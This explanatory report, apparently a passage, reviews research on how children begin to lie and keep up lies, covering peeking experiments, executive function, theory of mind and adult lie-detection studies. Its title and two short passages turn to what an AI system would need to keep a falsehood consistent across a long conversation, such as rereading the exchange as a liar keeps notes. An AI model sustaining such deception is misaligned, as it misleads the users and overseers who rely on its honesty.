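# Executive Function, Working Memory and Children's Lying, and What AI Systems Would Need to Sustain a Falsehood

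## How is children's lying studied, and what are executive function and theory of mind?

Children begin to lie at about two and a half and are still getting better at it several years later. Psychologists used to treat children's lying mainly as a moral subject, but more of them now see it as a cognitive one too, as Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*. A child may want to deceive someone but lack the mental abilities to succeed.

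Most of the evidence comes from the laboratory, because an observer at home seldom knows the truth well enough to recognise a lie. In one of the standard experiments, Victoria Talwar, a psychologist at McGill University, tells a child that there is a toy behind the child's chair and that peeking is forbidden. She then leaves the room while a hidden camera films. According to Philip Trum's profile of Talwar on the university's news site, 82 per cent of children peek within ten seconds. Talwar then returns and asks the child about it. In Trum's example, the child denies peeking, but when Talwar asks what the toy might be, the child says "A red doggie!" and gives the reason as "Because I saw it!"

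The child's "no" is a lie, a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to get someone else to believe it. Lie onset is the first false denial or claim, and also the age at which children begin to make one. This child can tell a lie but cannot yet manage lie maintenance, which means keeping later statements consistent with an earlier lie. "A red doggie" is a case of semantic leakage, in which a speaker's later answer reveals something the speaker could not know if the lie were true. The child might have guessed that the toy was a dog, but is very unlikely to have guessed that it was red. The last answer is a confession, and the child seems not to notice that it contradicts what he or she said a few seconds before.

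Adults also give themselves away by revealing things they should not know, and fictional detectives often catch them this way. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) used a short story to test whether children notice this kind of slip. A mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says that he did not put anything in her bed. Tom says that he did not put an apple in her bed. The researchers told this story to 128 Dutch-speaking children aged four to fourteen, and 73 per cent picked out Tom and could explain that he knew too much. The children were asked who had put the apple there, not who was lying, because young children do not fully understand the word. Those aged four to six often call an honest mistake a lie.

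### The temptation resistance task and the hide-and-seek task

Talwar's experiment is a version of the temptation resistance task. Williams (2015), in *The Development of Lie-telling*, traces the task to a procedure that Sears, Rau and Alpert published in 1965. Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan adapted it in 1989 to study lies. In their version, the experimenter tells the child not to peek at a toy, leaves the room, then returns and asks whether the child peeked. This showed only whether a child lied about peeking. In 2002, Talwar and Kang Lee added questions about the toy's identity, which let researchers also see whether the child kept up the lie when questioned further.

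For the follow-up question to work, the child must be unable to know the answer without looking. Many experimenters therefore have children guess toys from their sounds, ending with a toy whose sound doesn't identify it. In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, the children first guessed a pig, a duck and a cat from their noises. The forbidden toy was a dancing cactus that played songs such as "Happy Birthday". A child who then says "cactus" has almost certainly looked. Two-year-olds may not tolerate being alone, so some experimenters stay in the room and turn their backs.

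The share of peekers who deny peeking rises steeply with age. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) summarise earlier studies, which put it at 20 to 30 per cent among two-year-olds, about 50 to 60 per cent among four-year-olds and over 80 per cent after five. They also find the design odd, because children who obey have nothing to lie about, so the experimenter learns about lying only from children who gave in to temptation. Yet concealing the peek probably takes self-control, which those children have just failed to show. The design often excludes few children, since about 80 per cent of two- and three-year-olds peeked in earlier studies, but those it excludes are not a random subset.

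The hide-and-seek task avoids this difficulty because no one has to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues gave it to 97 preschool children in a city in eastern China, who were just under four years old on average at the first test. Each child chose ten favourite stickers and learned the rules over a few practice rounds. In each of ten rounds, the child hid a sticker in one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where the sticker was and always looked in the cup the child indicated. The child kept the sticker only if it was in the other cup. Each misleading answer earned a point, so scores ran from 0 to 10.

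If a child is asked "Where did you hide the sticker?" and points at a cup to mislead, researchers in this field usually count that as a lie. The child has not said anything, but pointing answers the question as a statement would.

The two tasks elicit different kinds of lie. In the temptation resistance task, the child, unprompted, hides a misdeed from the adult who gave the order. In hide-and-seek, the child misleads an opponent for gain, and the rules of the game encourage it. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* classes hide-and-seek as "gameplay deception", where the aim of the task is to deceive. Zhao's experimenters explained who would keep the sticker and left the children to work out the rest, without telling them to lie. A child who has scruples about lying or fears getting into trouble therefore has less reason to hold back in hide-and-seek, and a child who loses every sticker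 has more likely failed to see how to deceive the opponent or been unable to do it.

One limitation of hide-and-seek is that every round starts afresh. The experimenter never asks a second question about the same sticker, so the child has no story to keep straight. The game can therefore show something about lie onset but nothing about lie maintenance. Ten rounds also provide less information than ten independent observations would, because most children do much the same thing each time. At Zhao's first test, the average score was 4.55, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 4.56. On a scale from 0 to 10, a spread that wide can arise only if most children score near one end or the other. A typical child had either grasped the trick and used it nearly every time, or pointed honestly and kept losing stickers.

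### Executive function and its tests

Executive function is the set of mental processes that control thought and action towards a goal. According to Diamond (2020), in *Executive functions*, people need these processes whenever acting automatically would be unwise or impossible. She counts three core processes, inhibitory control, working memory and cognitive flexibility, and regards planning as an ability that people build from them.

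Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a strong but unwanted response. One common test for young children is the day-night Stroop task, in which the child sees a series of cards and must say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Psychologists call this conflict inhibition, which means withholding one action and giving a competing one instead. Response inhibition is less demanding because the child only has to withhold an action. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested it by putting a crisp under a transparent cup and measuring how long each child would wait, up to 60 seconds for children of one and a half and 90 seconds for two-year-olds.

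Zhao and colleagues used a flanker task, in which the child must ignore distractions. Several fish appear on a screen, and the child feeds the hungry one by pressing the arrow key for the direction it faces, whichever way the others face. The researchers scored the task by dividing reaction time by accuracy. A high score therefore means weak inhibitory control, so a negative association with the score means a positive association with inhibitory control.

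Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using or changing it. In the digit span task, an experimenter reads out a string of numbers and the child repeats them, either in the same order or backwards. Diamond argues that only the backward version tests working memory, because repeating numbers in the same order requires only holding them in mind, which is short-term memory. Zhao and colleagues combined the two versions into one score, a common practice that Diamond regrets in a widely used intelligence test for children. If their working memory score fails to predict lying, part of the reason may be that it also measured short-term memory.

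Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch from one rule or point of view to another. Researchers often test it with a card-sorting game, using cards that show, say, red and blue trucks and boats. The child first sorts the cards by colour, and then the experimenter changes the rule to shape. Three-year-olds tend to keep sorting by colour. Most children can make the switch by four and a half or five.

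Planning means working out several steps ahead before acting. In the Tower of London, coloured balls sit on pegs, and the child must move them one at a time until they match a model, in as few moves as possible. A careless first move can make the rest impossible, so it helps to think the sequence through. According to Diamond, planning develops fastest between about seven and ten, well after most children have told their first lie.

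Diamond warns that almost no test draws on one executive function alone. A child may fail a working memory test because of weak inhibitory control, or an inhibition test because they forgot the rule. The day-night task, for example, requires a child to remember the odd rule and suppress the natural word. Williams makes the same criticism of research on lying, noting that much of the evidence that working memory helps children lie comes from Stroop tasks that also require inhibitory control.

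The amount of overlap depends on age, and researchers express it as a correlation. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. When r is near 1, children who score high on one measure also score high on the other. When it is near 0, one score doesn't help predict the other, and when it is below 0, high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. A correlation does not show that either ability produces the other, since both may simply grow as children get older.

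Shing and colleagues, whose figures Diamond reports, found a correlation of 0.98 between working memory and inhibitory control in children aged 4 to 7. It fell to 0.81 at ages 7 to 9.5 and to 0.32 at ages 9.5 to 14.5. Taken at face value, the first figure means that the two abilities are practically the same at the ages when lying increases rapidly, so there is little basis for crediting a preschooler's lie to inhibitory control and not working memory. But Diamond lists eight later studies that found the two abilities to be distinguishable even in preschool children. The question is unsettled, and it affects how to interpret most of the findings below about young liars.

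### Theory of mind and false belief

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe, and it develops in stages. The scale that Zhao and colleagues used has five tasks, which test whether a child understands that people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that one person may know what another does not, that a person can believe something false, and that a person with a false belief will have feelings that fit that belief. The third, knowing that someone else has not seen what you have seen, already matters for a lie about peeking.

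Psychologists studying theory of mind have focused mostly on false belief. A child with first-order false-belief understanding grasps that someone can hold a belief that does not match reality. The classic test, which Wimmer and Perner devised in 1983, is a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because that is where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Three-year-olds typically say the drawer, as if Maxi must know what they know. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of this kind and found that preschool children went from below chance to above chance with age, in different countries and with many variants of the story. They took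 this as evidence that children's understanding really changes, against critics who held that younger children fail only because the questions are confusing.

Second-order false-belief understanding is the ability to understand what one person wrongly thinks another person believes. Yeter and colleagues tested it with a story about Kevin and his sister Marieke. Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Marieke moves it to the toy box, and Kevin sees her through the window without her noticing. Their mother later moves the chocolate again, so that a child cannot answer correctly just by naming its real location. The child must then say where Marieke thinks Kevin will look. Kevin believes the chocolate is in the toy box, but Marieke does not know that he saw her move it, so the correct answer is the drawer. Children usually come to understand such cases between the ages of five and nine,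 compared with four or five for first-order false beliefs.

This might bear on lying. A child who says "no, I didn't peek" needs at most the idea that the experimenter was out of the room and can come to believe it. The follow-up question "what do you think the toy is?" is harder, because a good answer depends on what the experimenter thinks the child knows, and an innocent child would know nothing. Older children seem to reason in some such way. Trum describes them feigning ignorance, or inventing another lie to explain how they knew the right answer.

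### Three levels of lying

Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, tested children aged three to eight with the temptation resistance task and proposed that lying develops through three levels tied to these steps in theory of mind. Primary lies are simple false denials, and the child may give little or no thought to what the listener believes. Secondary lies are deliberate attempts to mislead that rely on first-order false-belief understanding, but the child cannot yet keep them up under questioning. At the tertiary level, second-order understanding helps the child keep later answers consistent with the lie.

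Later researchers give different ages when they describe the model.

| Level | Yeter and colleagues | Williams | Białecka-Pikul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | from about 2 | 2 to 3 | before 4 |
| Secondary | from 3 to 4 | from 3 to 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Tertiary | from 6 to 8 | from 7 to 8 | over 7 |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the age at which some children reach a stage is earlier than the age by which most have reached it. But the model is a proposal, and its lowest level has the least evidence. Williams notes that Talwar and Lee's sample included no children between two and three, the age at which primary lies should appear.

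Some researchers also doubt that primary lies are lies at all. A two-year-old who says "no" may mean something closer to "I wish I hadn't". William and Clara Stern wrote of "pseudo-lies" as early as 1909, and Białecka-Pikul and colleagues share their doubt, pointing out that most children cannot pass a false-belief test before about four. If a lie is an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false, a denial without that aim is not a lie. An experimenter who hears only "no" cannot tell whether the child meant to deceive. So the age of lie onset, as researchers measure it, is the age of the first false denial, and the first intended deception may come later.

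The rest of this report depends on which of these abilities a child needs to tell a first lie and which the child needs to keep it up. The two sets may well differ, and a child who can tell a lie may be years away from being able to maintain it. For an AI system that holds a long conversation, producing one false sentence and keeping fifty later answers consistent with it are also different tasks. Evidence about children may not be able to show whether the system would need anything like a child's inhibitory control or working memory for these tasks.

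## Why should lying demand more of the mind than telling the truth?

Someone who answers a question truthfully usually only has to remember the answer. A liar must also hold that answer back, think of something else to say, and make sure it fits with what the listener already knows. If lying involves this extra work, it should draw on inhibitory control and working memory, and children should get better at it as those abilities grow. Researchers who look for a link between executive function and children's lying generally start from this argument, but the direct evidence that lying takes more effort than honesty comes mostly from adults.

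### The activation-decision-construction model

Jeffrey Walczyk, a psychologist at Louisiana Tech University, developed an influential version of the argument called the activation-decision-construction model. It describes lies that people tell in answer to a question, the kind the temptation resistance task elicits.

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) breaks a lie told in answer to a question into three steps. In the activation step, the question brings the truth out of long-term memory, usually automatically. In the decision step, the speaker considers the truth and the situation and may choose to lie, most often out of self-interest. The speaker then has to hold back the truthful answer, which is harder if they have given it many times before. In the construction step, they make up a plausible, consistent false answer. People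 often change the truth only slightly, which takes less invention and tends to sound more believable.

*A social-cognitive framework for understanding serious lies* (Walczyk, Harris and colleagues, 2014), a paper on high-stakes lies, later added an action step. *Searching for truth in dishonesty* (Förster, 2019) explains that the speaker has to keep suppressing the truth while delivering the lie, while also monitoring their own behaviour and watching how the listener reacts.

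Researchers know least about the decision to lie. According to *Telling Lies*, experimenters find it much easier to instruct people to lie than to let them choose, so only a few studies have looked at how people decide. *Utilizing the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory to predict children's hypothetical decisions to deceive* was the first study to apply the model's cost-benefit formula for this step to children, and it covered only hypothetical lies.

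Each step of a lie makes its own demands. The speaker must hold the truth in working memory from the moment the question brings it to mind. According to *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, the speaker also needs theory of mind at this point to work out what the other person wants. Holding back the truthful answer takes inhibitory control. Constructing the lie takes working memory again, because the speaker must keep track of the truth, the false version and what the listener knows. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) add cognitive flexibility, arguing that most liars mix true and false details and have to switch between them. Planning has no step of its own, but people use it when they prepare a lie in advance.

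Walczyk and colleagues developed the model with adults, but it yields predictions about children. When an adult asks "Did you peek?", the false answer is a single word, the opposite of the true one, so the child has almost nothing to make up. The hard part should be holding back "yes", so lie onset should depend mainly on inhibitory control. Lie maintenance should depend more on working memory, because every later answer has to agree with the lie and with whatever the listener knows. Walczyk and colleagues list these two requirements first among the things that make lying hard. A child with good inhibitory control and a weak working memory should deny peeking and then name the toy. O'Connor and colleagues have tested the model on children, and their results appear below with the evidence on lie maintenance.

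These predictions also assume that differences in inhibitory control affect which children lie. Even if lying takes inhibitory control, saying "no" instead of "yes" may take so little that nearly every three-year-old has enough. In that case, the children who confess are the ones who don't want to lie or haven't thought of it. Executive function should correlate with lying only where a task is too hard for some of the children and manageable for others.

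### The toy question, step by step

A child peeks at a red toy dog and then denies having looked. When Talwar asks what the toy might be, the child can only answer without exposing the lie by keeping four things in mind.

| What the child must keep in mind | What happens if the child loses track of it |
|---|---|
| The toy is a red dog | The child no longer knows which answer to avoid |
| "I said I didn't peek" | The question looks like an ordinary guessing game, and the child gives the right answer |
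| The adult was out of the room and doesn't know that the child looked | The child sees no point in hiding anything |
| A child who hadn't looked would have to guess | The child gives an answer that is too good, such as the colour |

Remembering the truth makes lying harder. A child who had completely forgotten the toy could safely make an honest guess, but a child who remembers it has to keep it in mind to avoid revealing it, and the more it is in mind, the more easily it slips out. Lane and Wegner, whose four studies Walczyk and colleagues review, found that keeping a secret made it come to mind more readily than other memories.

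In the model's terms, the question activates "dog" at once. If the child has just been guessing toys from their sounds, "dog" is also the kind of answer he or she has been practising. Deciding to lie is harder than it was for "Did you peek?", because the toy question doesn't mention peeking, and the child has to see without prompting that it bears on the earlier denial. If the child sees this, construction begins. The answer can't be "dog", but it should be something that could have made the sound, and the child has to think of it and say it while "dog" is still the first word that comes to mind. Then Talwar asks why the child thinks so. Now the child also has to give a reason, and remember the invented guess along with everything else.

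A child can lie with little effort by saying "I don't know", which takes inhibitory control but almost no construction and commits the child to nothing. Walczyk and colleagues make a similar point about adults, who can plausibly claim not to remember small details. Trum reported that older children do feign ignorance. An experimenter who only counts leaks therefore can't tell whether a child who avoids semantic leakage managed all the items in the table or gave an answer that made most of them unnecessary.

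Telling the truth is sometimes harder than lying. It can require recalling an old memory, qualifying an answer to make it accurate, or forming an opinion on the spot. In one of Walczyk's experiments, students took longer to recall their real scores on standardised tests than to lie about them. The child faces none of these difficulties, having seen the toy a moment ago, and could name it in a word. According to the model, when the truth is fresh and the question unexpected, only a liar should have to make an extra effort.

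### Does lying cost adults more effort?

Most researchers who test whether lying takes more mental effort in adults measure how long people take to answer. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 studies with 792 participants. In the most common design, people answer a long series of simple yes/no questions on a computer, such as "Is your name Twan?", and an instruction or a colour tells them whether to answer truthfully or lie. Truthful answers took 1,019 milliseconds on average and lies took 1,205. The difference was 1.45 standard deviations (written d = 1.45), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The paper also cites an earlier meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues, covering 114 studies and 3,307 people, in which lies also took longer.

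Two experiments that Förster describes suggest that the delay arises because the truth comes to mind first, as the model supposes. Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere put an irrelevant "yes" or "no" above and below each question. People lied faster when the word matched the truthful answer, even though they had to give the opposite answer. Presumably the word helped them with the first step, recalling the truth. Duran, Dale and McNamara had people answer by moving a cursor to "yes" or "no". When people lied, the cursor's path to the false answer bent towards the truthful one.

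These tasks leave out much of what lying involves. The experimenter decides when participants lie, the false answer is always the opposite of the true one, and participants don't have to convince anyone. The tasks therefore measure the difficulty of overriding the truth but very little of the difficulty of constructing a lie. This makes them a reasonable adult counterpart to "Did you peek?" but a poor counterpart to the toy question.

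In Förster's own experiments, participants classified a tone and, almost at the same moment, answered a question honestly or dishonestly. By varying the interval between the two tasks, she could work out which stage of processing takes longer when people lie. Lying mainly slowed the stage of choosing a response, which people cannot carry out efficiently for two tasks at once.

If lying uses up a limited capacity, it should become even harder when people have to do something else at the same time. Vrij and colleagues proposed in 2006 that interviewers could use this to catch liars. Verschuere and colleagues pooled 21 studies, some of which made participants remember a string of letters, while others put them under time pressure, deprived them of sleep or questioned them in a foreign language. Under this extra load, the gap in response time between lies and truths shrank slightly, by 0.18 standard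 deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). Lies took about as long as they did without the load (1,201 milliseconds), while truthful answers slowed to 1,054. The gap widened significantly in only two of the studies and narrowed significantly in eight.

Verschuere and colleagues suggest that remembering the truth also takes some mental capacity, so a person with too much to do loses the advantage of honesty. The shrinking of that advantage under load may not be a dependable finding, because it came almost entirely from the unpublished studies (0.34, against 0.02 in the published ones) and the results varied widely between studies. Even so, the evidence doesn't support the idea that load hurts liars more.

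This counts against the idea that lying strains working memory, though the yes/no tasks required little working memory. Walczyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Patterson that comes closer to a real lie. Truth-tellers ran an errand at the university bookshop, while liars prepared a story about having done so. Both groups then did arithmetic during an interview. The liars were no slower at the sums and only slightly less accurate, but that may be because they had prepared their stories.

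Recordings of brain activity are consistent with the reaction times. Sai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Does deception involve more cognitive control than truth-telling?*, pooled 32 papers with 1,091 participants. They found that the N2 and the medial frontal negativity, two brief negative shifts in scalp voltage that researchers take as signs of cognitive control, were both stronger when people lied. Expressed as a correlation, the effect was 0.25 for the N2, which they call medium, and 0.51 for the medial frontal negativity, though the larger figure is based on only seven results. The difference also depended on the kind of task. Like the reaction times, the recordings mainly show what happens when people lie on instruction, and Sai and colleagues call for more studies of spontaneous lies.

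Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues tested whether people with stronger mental abilities lied more convincingly when they had to make up the lies themselves. They recruited 400 adults in Poland and picked topics on which each had a firm view, ranging from abortion to whether Robert Lewandowski is the best Polish footballer. Each participant argued for their real opinion and for its opposite, aloud on one topic and in writing on another. They had to speak for at least two minutes without preparation, and had at least five minutes to write. Three people then read each text or speech transcript and judged whether the participant meant it.

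Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, predicted how credible the spoken lies were, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Scores for working memory, task switching and verbal fluency did not improve the prediction. None of the measures significantly predicted how credible the written lies were, and the researchers think this is because writers had time to plan and revise.

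Neither negative finding is as firm as it may appear. The researchers entered intelligence into the analysis first, and because it overlaps heavily with executive function, the other measures could explain only the variation that remained. The estimated effect of intelligence was 0.05 for spoken lies and 0.03 for written ones, each with a standard error of 0.02, so the estimates are too close to show that speech and writing differ. Readers also identified only 56 per cent of the spoken lies and 50 per cent of the written ones, little or no better than chance, so the credibility ratings must contain a lot of guesswork. No one asked the liars a follow-up question, so the study has no bearing on how people maintain a lie.

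### Prepared alibis

The effort of lying also depends on the lie. Walczyk and colleagues accept that everyday lies take little effort, because people seldom worry about being caught. They also extended the model to cover rehearsed lies. Someone who has rehearsed has to remember to lie but no longer has to decide to, and recalls the false answer instead of constructing it, so a rehearsed lie should take less effort than one made up on the spot.

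Förster found that preparation can do more than make lying less demanding. She had 44 participants go into a room alone, where a letter told them to draw a triangle and a circle, tear the sheet in half and hide the pieces. The letter then told them to pretend, as an alibi, that they had switched on the computer, used a USB stick and sent a file by e-mail. Afterwards they answered yes/no questions on a screen, where the colour of the text showed whether they should answer honestly or give the opposite answer. For questions about their ordinary day, they followed the colours. For questions about what they had done in the room, they had to treat the alibi as the truth, so they answered according to the alibi when they saw the "honest" colour and according to what they had really done when they saw the "opposite" colour.

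Förster excluded eight people who had got at least half the answers wrong in one of the conditions, which left 36. On ordinary questions, they took longer to give false answers than true ones, as is usual, and the effect was very large (dz = 2.31, where dz is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people). On questions about the room the effect reversed, and they gave answers that fitted the alibi faster than true ones (dz = -1.87) and with fewer errors. A second experiment, in which 38 people answered by sliding a finger across a tablet, also showed a reversal.

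To check whether the questions had caused the reversal, Förster ran a control experiment with 44 people who did the same things in the room but had no alibi to defend. This time, false answers about the room were slower than true ones (dz = 1.95), so the reversal came from the instruction to use the alibi.

To test whether the alibi had replaced the truth as the first thing to come to mind, Förster added the irrelevant "yes" and "no" from the experiment by Debey and colleagues. On ordinary questions, people answered faster when the word matched the truth. On questions about the room, neither word made any difference, although the one that matched the alibi should have helped if the alibi had become the default. Förster suggests that people may have learned to suppress the truth automatically, or that the alibi did become the default but took longer to retrieve.

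The colours may also have contributed to the reversal. People gave the alibi in response to the "honest" colour and the truth in response to the "opposite" one. Anyone who responded to the "opposite" colour by recalling the alibi and flipping it would have been slow to give the true answer, however well they remembered what they had done. In a later study by Suchotzki, Berlijn, Donath and Gamer, which Förster cites, an alibi removed the difference between lies and truths without reversing it. The safer conclusion is that a ready-made alibi can make lying no harder than telling the truth, at least for simple questions that the alibi covers.

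Preparing a lie does not remove all the mental work of telling it. *Telling Lies* points out that, in the extended model, rehearsed liars still have a decision to make, because when the question comes they must remind themselves that they meant to lie about it. Liars may also face questions they have not prepared for. In an experiment that Walczyk and colleagues review, Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who had either had lunch together or were pretending they had. All the pairs had time to prepare, but the interviewers asked about details that few would have thought to agree on, such as who arrived first and who sat nearest the door. Inconsistencies in the pairs' answers allowed observers to tell liars from truth-tellers at better than chance. Walczyk's own group asked people surprise questions about their lives, several of them logically connected, and measured both inconsistencies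 and response times. They classified liars and truth-tellers with up to 89 per cent accuracy, and could detect rehearsed lies. The group warns that little can be concluded about real suspects from such figures, which come mostly from college students with little to lose.

Asking a child "What do you think the toy is?" has much the same effect as asking the pairs about the door. The child has an answer ready for "Did you peek?" but probably not for this question. A preschool child has little chance to prepare, because the adult comes back soon after the peek and the child can't yet write anything down.

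An adult who writes down the story, and what they have told to whom, no longer has to keep the truth, the earlier denial and the listener's knowledge in their head. They can check each new answer against their notes, and a mistake shows them how the story needs extending. Working memory may be what limits children's ability to maintain a lie, but it need not limit a liar who keeps good notes, or an AI system that can reread the whole conversation before it answers. Notes help less with the other half of the toy question, because the liar still has to notice that an innocent-sounding question touches the lie and work out what someone with nothing to hide would say.

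## Does inhibitory control predict which children start to lie?

If falsely saying "no" is hard mainly because a child has to hold back "yes", children with stronger inhibitory control should start to lie sooner. Talwar and Lee linked executive function to lying in 2008, but they tested no one under three. To find out what helps children start lying, researchers have to test them at an age when most still confess.

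### Two- and three-year-olds who peek

*Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children* (Evans and Lee, 2013) was the first laboratory study to show that two-year-olds lie unprompted. Darwin had already concluded in 1877 that his son tried to deceive him at 30 months, and when Wilson, Smith and Ross observed families at home, 65 per cent of the two-year-olds lied at least once.

Evans and Lee gave the temptation resistance task to 65 children aged 25 to 48 months, who sat facing away from the toy. The experimenter stayed in the room and rummaged through a bin for a minute with her back to the child. She then stood up, turned around and covered the toy with a cloth before asking her questions.

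Hidden cameras showed that 52 of the 65 children peeked. When the experimenter stood up, 45 of those 52 returned to their places with their backs to the toy, so they evidently knew they weren't supposed to look. About 21 of the 52 (40 per cent) then denied peeking.

Lying increased abruptly with age. *Why be Skeptical?* (Secular Frontier, 2014), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that nine of the ten peekers aged 43 to 48 months lied, compared with only 25 to 33 per cent of peekers in the younger groups. *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that 76 per cent of the liars then gave themselves away by naming the toy.

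The children also took several tests of executive function. In the shape Stroop task, they had to point to a small picture of a fruit and ignore a bigger one. In the Gift Delay task, they had to resist a present. After controlling for age, Evans and Lee found that children who did better on the Stroop task were more likely to lie, but Gift Delay scores did not predict lying. Evans and Lee concluded that the youngest children may be honest because they lack the executive function to lie, rather than because they have stronger morals.

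The Stroop result is weaker support for inhibitory control than it looks, partly because the task also draws on working memory, as Jarrett notes. The result also depends heavily on the control for age. Nine of the 21 liars came from the ten oldest peekers, who presumably did better on the Stroop task too. If the analysis assumed that lying rises steadily with age, it would not have fully accounted for a jump at 43 months, and some of that age effect could have been attributed to Stroop scores. Analyzing the younger children alone would help check this, but only about a dozen of them lied.

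In *Young Deceivers*, Williams, Leduc and colleagues (2016) largely avoided the problem by testing children of nearly the same age. Their 65 participants averaged just under 32 months old, with a standard deviation of less than two months. Of these, 58 peeked, and 17 of the 58 lied. The liars did better than the confessors on the Whisper task, which tests inhibitory control by having children whisper names they would normally say aloud. They also did better on a planning task called Kitten Delivery. Williams, whose thesis includes the same study, found no difference between the two groups in theory of mind.

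Age can't explain much of that result, but general ability might. The liars were also better than the confessors at telling true statements from false ones, so they scored higher on three quite different tests. They may have been more advanced overall, or better at following what an adult was asking them. To credit inhibitory control in particular, a study would have to show that it still predicted lying among children with equal language skills.

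Leduc and colleagues gave the Whisper task to a similar group of 67 children aged 25 to 43 months. Of these, 63 peeked, and 26 of those who peeked lied. Inhibitory control again predicted lying. Understanding that one person may know something another doesn't also predicted lying, and may have been the better predictor. Working memory did not significantly predict lying.

### Where inhibitory control made no difference

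The largest study of this age group had a different result. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues timed how long 252 Polish children would wait for a crisp at one and a half and again at two. At two and a half, the children did the temptation resistance task and played a computer game in which they had to press a red button when a dog or cat appeared but not when a frog did.

Inhibitory control predicted which children peeked, but among the peekers, liars and confessors scored almost the same. At two, the children who later obeyed had waited 73 seconds for the crisp on average, while the future peekers had waited 47. In the game, the children who obeyed held back on 3.5 of the five frog trials and the peekers on 2.3. Liars had waited 44 seconds at two and held back on 2.4 frog trials, compared with 48 seconds and 2.5 trials for confessors.

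Only 24 peekers counted as liars, and half of them never denied peeking. Many of these very young children didn't answer the question, so the researchers counted a silent child as a liar if the child then failed to name the toy in the box, a bear, when asked what was inside. A child who had peeked but was too shy to answer either question would also be counted as a liar. The comparison of frog trials included only 11 liars and 13 confessors because many children had missing scores. With groups that small, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

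| Study | Children | Peeked | Peekers who lied | Inhibition tests that predicted lying | Inhibition tests that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Lee | 65, aged 25 to 48 months | 80% | 40% | Shape Stroop | Gift Delay |
| Williams and colleagues | 65, about 32 months | 89% | 29% | Whisper | none |
| Leduc and colleagues | 67, aged 25 to 43 months | 94% | 41% | Whisper | none |
| Białecka-Pikul and colleagues | 252, about 30 months | 35% | 27% | none | Waiting for a crisp, button game |

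The four studies include fewer than ninety liars in total, so no single result is strong evidence, but the results divide in a way that makes sense given what each task requires. Gift Delay, the wait for a crisp and the frog trials all require a child to do nothing for a while. The shape Stroop and Whisper tasks require a child to hold back one response and give another, as a child does when saying "no" instead of "yes". Conflict inhibition may therefore matter for a first lie where response inhibition does not. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues class their button game as a conflict task, but on the frog trials the child has no competing response to give.

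That explanation fits the results after the fact, and one larger study counts against it. Williams, Ahern and Lyon (2019), in *The Relation Between Young Children's False Statements and Response Latency, Executive Functioning*, analysed a game in which 158 children aged two to five won prizes for saying something false. Scores on a Stroop task, the standard test of conflict inhibition, were unrelated to how well the children did. The children were not trying to deceive anyone, so the game may have left out something that makes inhibition matter. But it did require them to say one thing while looking at another.

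### Are the first denials lies?

The researchers in all these studies assume that a child who peeks and says "no" is lying and that a child who peeks and says "yes" is being honest. The Polish results give some reason to doubt both assumptions, because Białecka-Pikul and colleagues also asked the 163 children who had not peeked, and 65 of them said they had.

Among the children who answered, 68 per cent of peekers and 52 per cent of non-peekers said "yes". Truthful answers would produce a difference in this direction, but with only 37 peekers answering, it is too small to rule out chance. A two-and-a-half-year-old's answer to "Did you peek?" seems to contain little information about whether the child peeked.

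Young children tend to say "yes" to adults' questions whatever the facts, a habit researchers call a yes-bias. If a toddler's "yes" is only a habit, some of the children whom researchers classed as honest were merely agreeing with the adult rather than confessing. The yes-bias also offers another reason why inhibitory control might go with lying. Earlier work on four-year-olds linked a strong yes-bias to weak inhibitory control. A child who can resist the habit will say "no" more often, which the experimenter records as a lie if the child peeked and as an honest answer if not. The Polish children who obeyed and then falsely confessed had waited 65 seconds for the crisp at age two, while those who obeyed and answered truthfully had waited 82. Inhibitory control seemed to help children give the right answer, whether or not it also helped any of them deceive.

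A toddler's "no" may only express a wish. *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements* (Ahern, Lyon and Quas, 2011) distinguishes answers based on what a child believes from answers based on what a child wants. Children first use "no" to express their desires, and only later to deny that something is the case. A child expressing a wish remembers the truth but isn't attending to it, so isn't trying to hide it.

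This is hard to test with the temptation resistance task, because the peek is over and the toy is covered by the time the adult asks. Polak and Harris tried to rule out forgetting by allowing some children to touch a toy guitar and forbidding others. All the children who had permission admitted touching it, while many of the others denied it. But Ahern and colleagues point out that forbidding an action also makes it less desirable, so a child who answered according to their wishes would behave the same way.

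They instead designed a game in which the child could see the truth, and Williams, Ahern and Lyon later analysed the data from it. The experimenter told each child to always say that they had a bird, and rewarded them with a coin for doing so. After some practice, the child saw pictures of fish and answered three kinds of question. The child could answer "Do you win?" or "Do you lose?" by thinking only about the prize. "Do you have a bird?" and "Do you have a fish?" were about the picture itself. "What do you have?" required the child to produce the false word.

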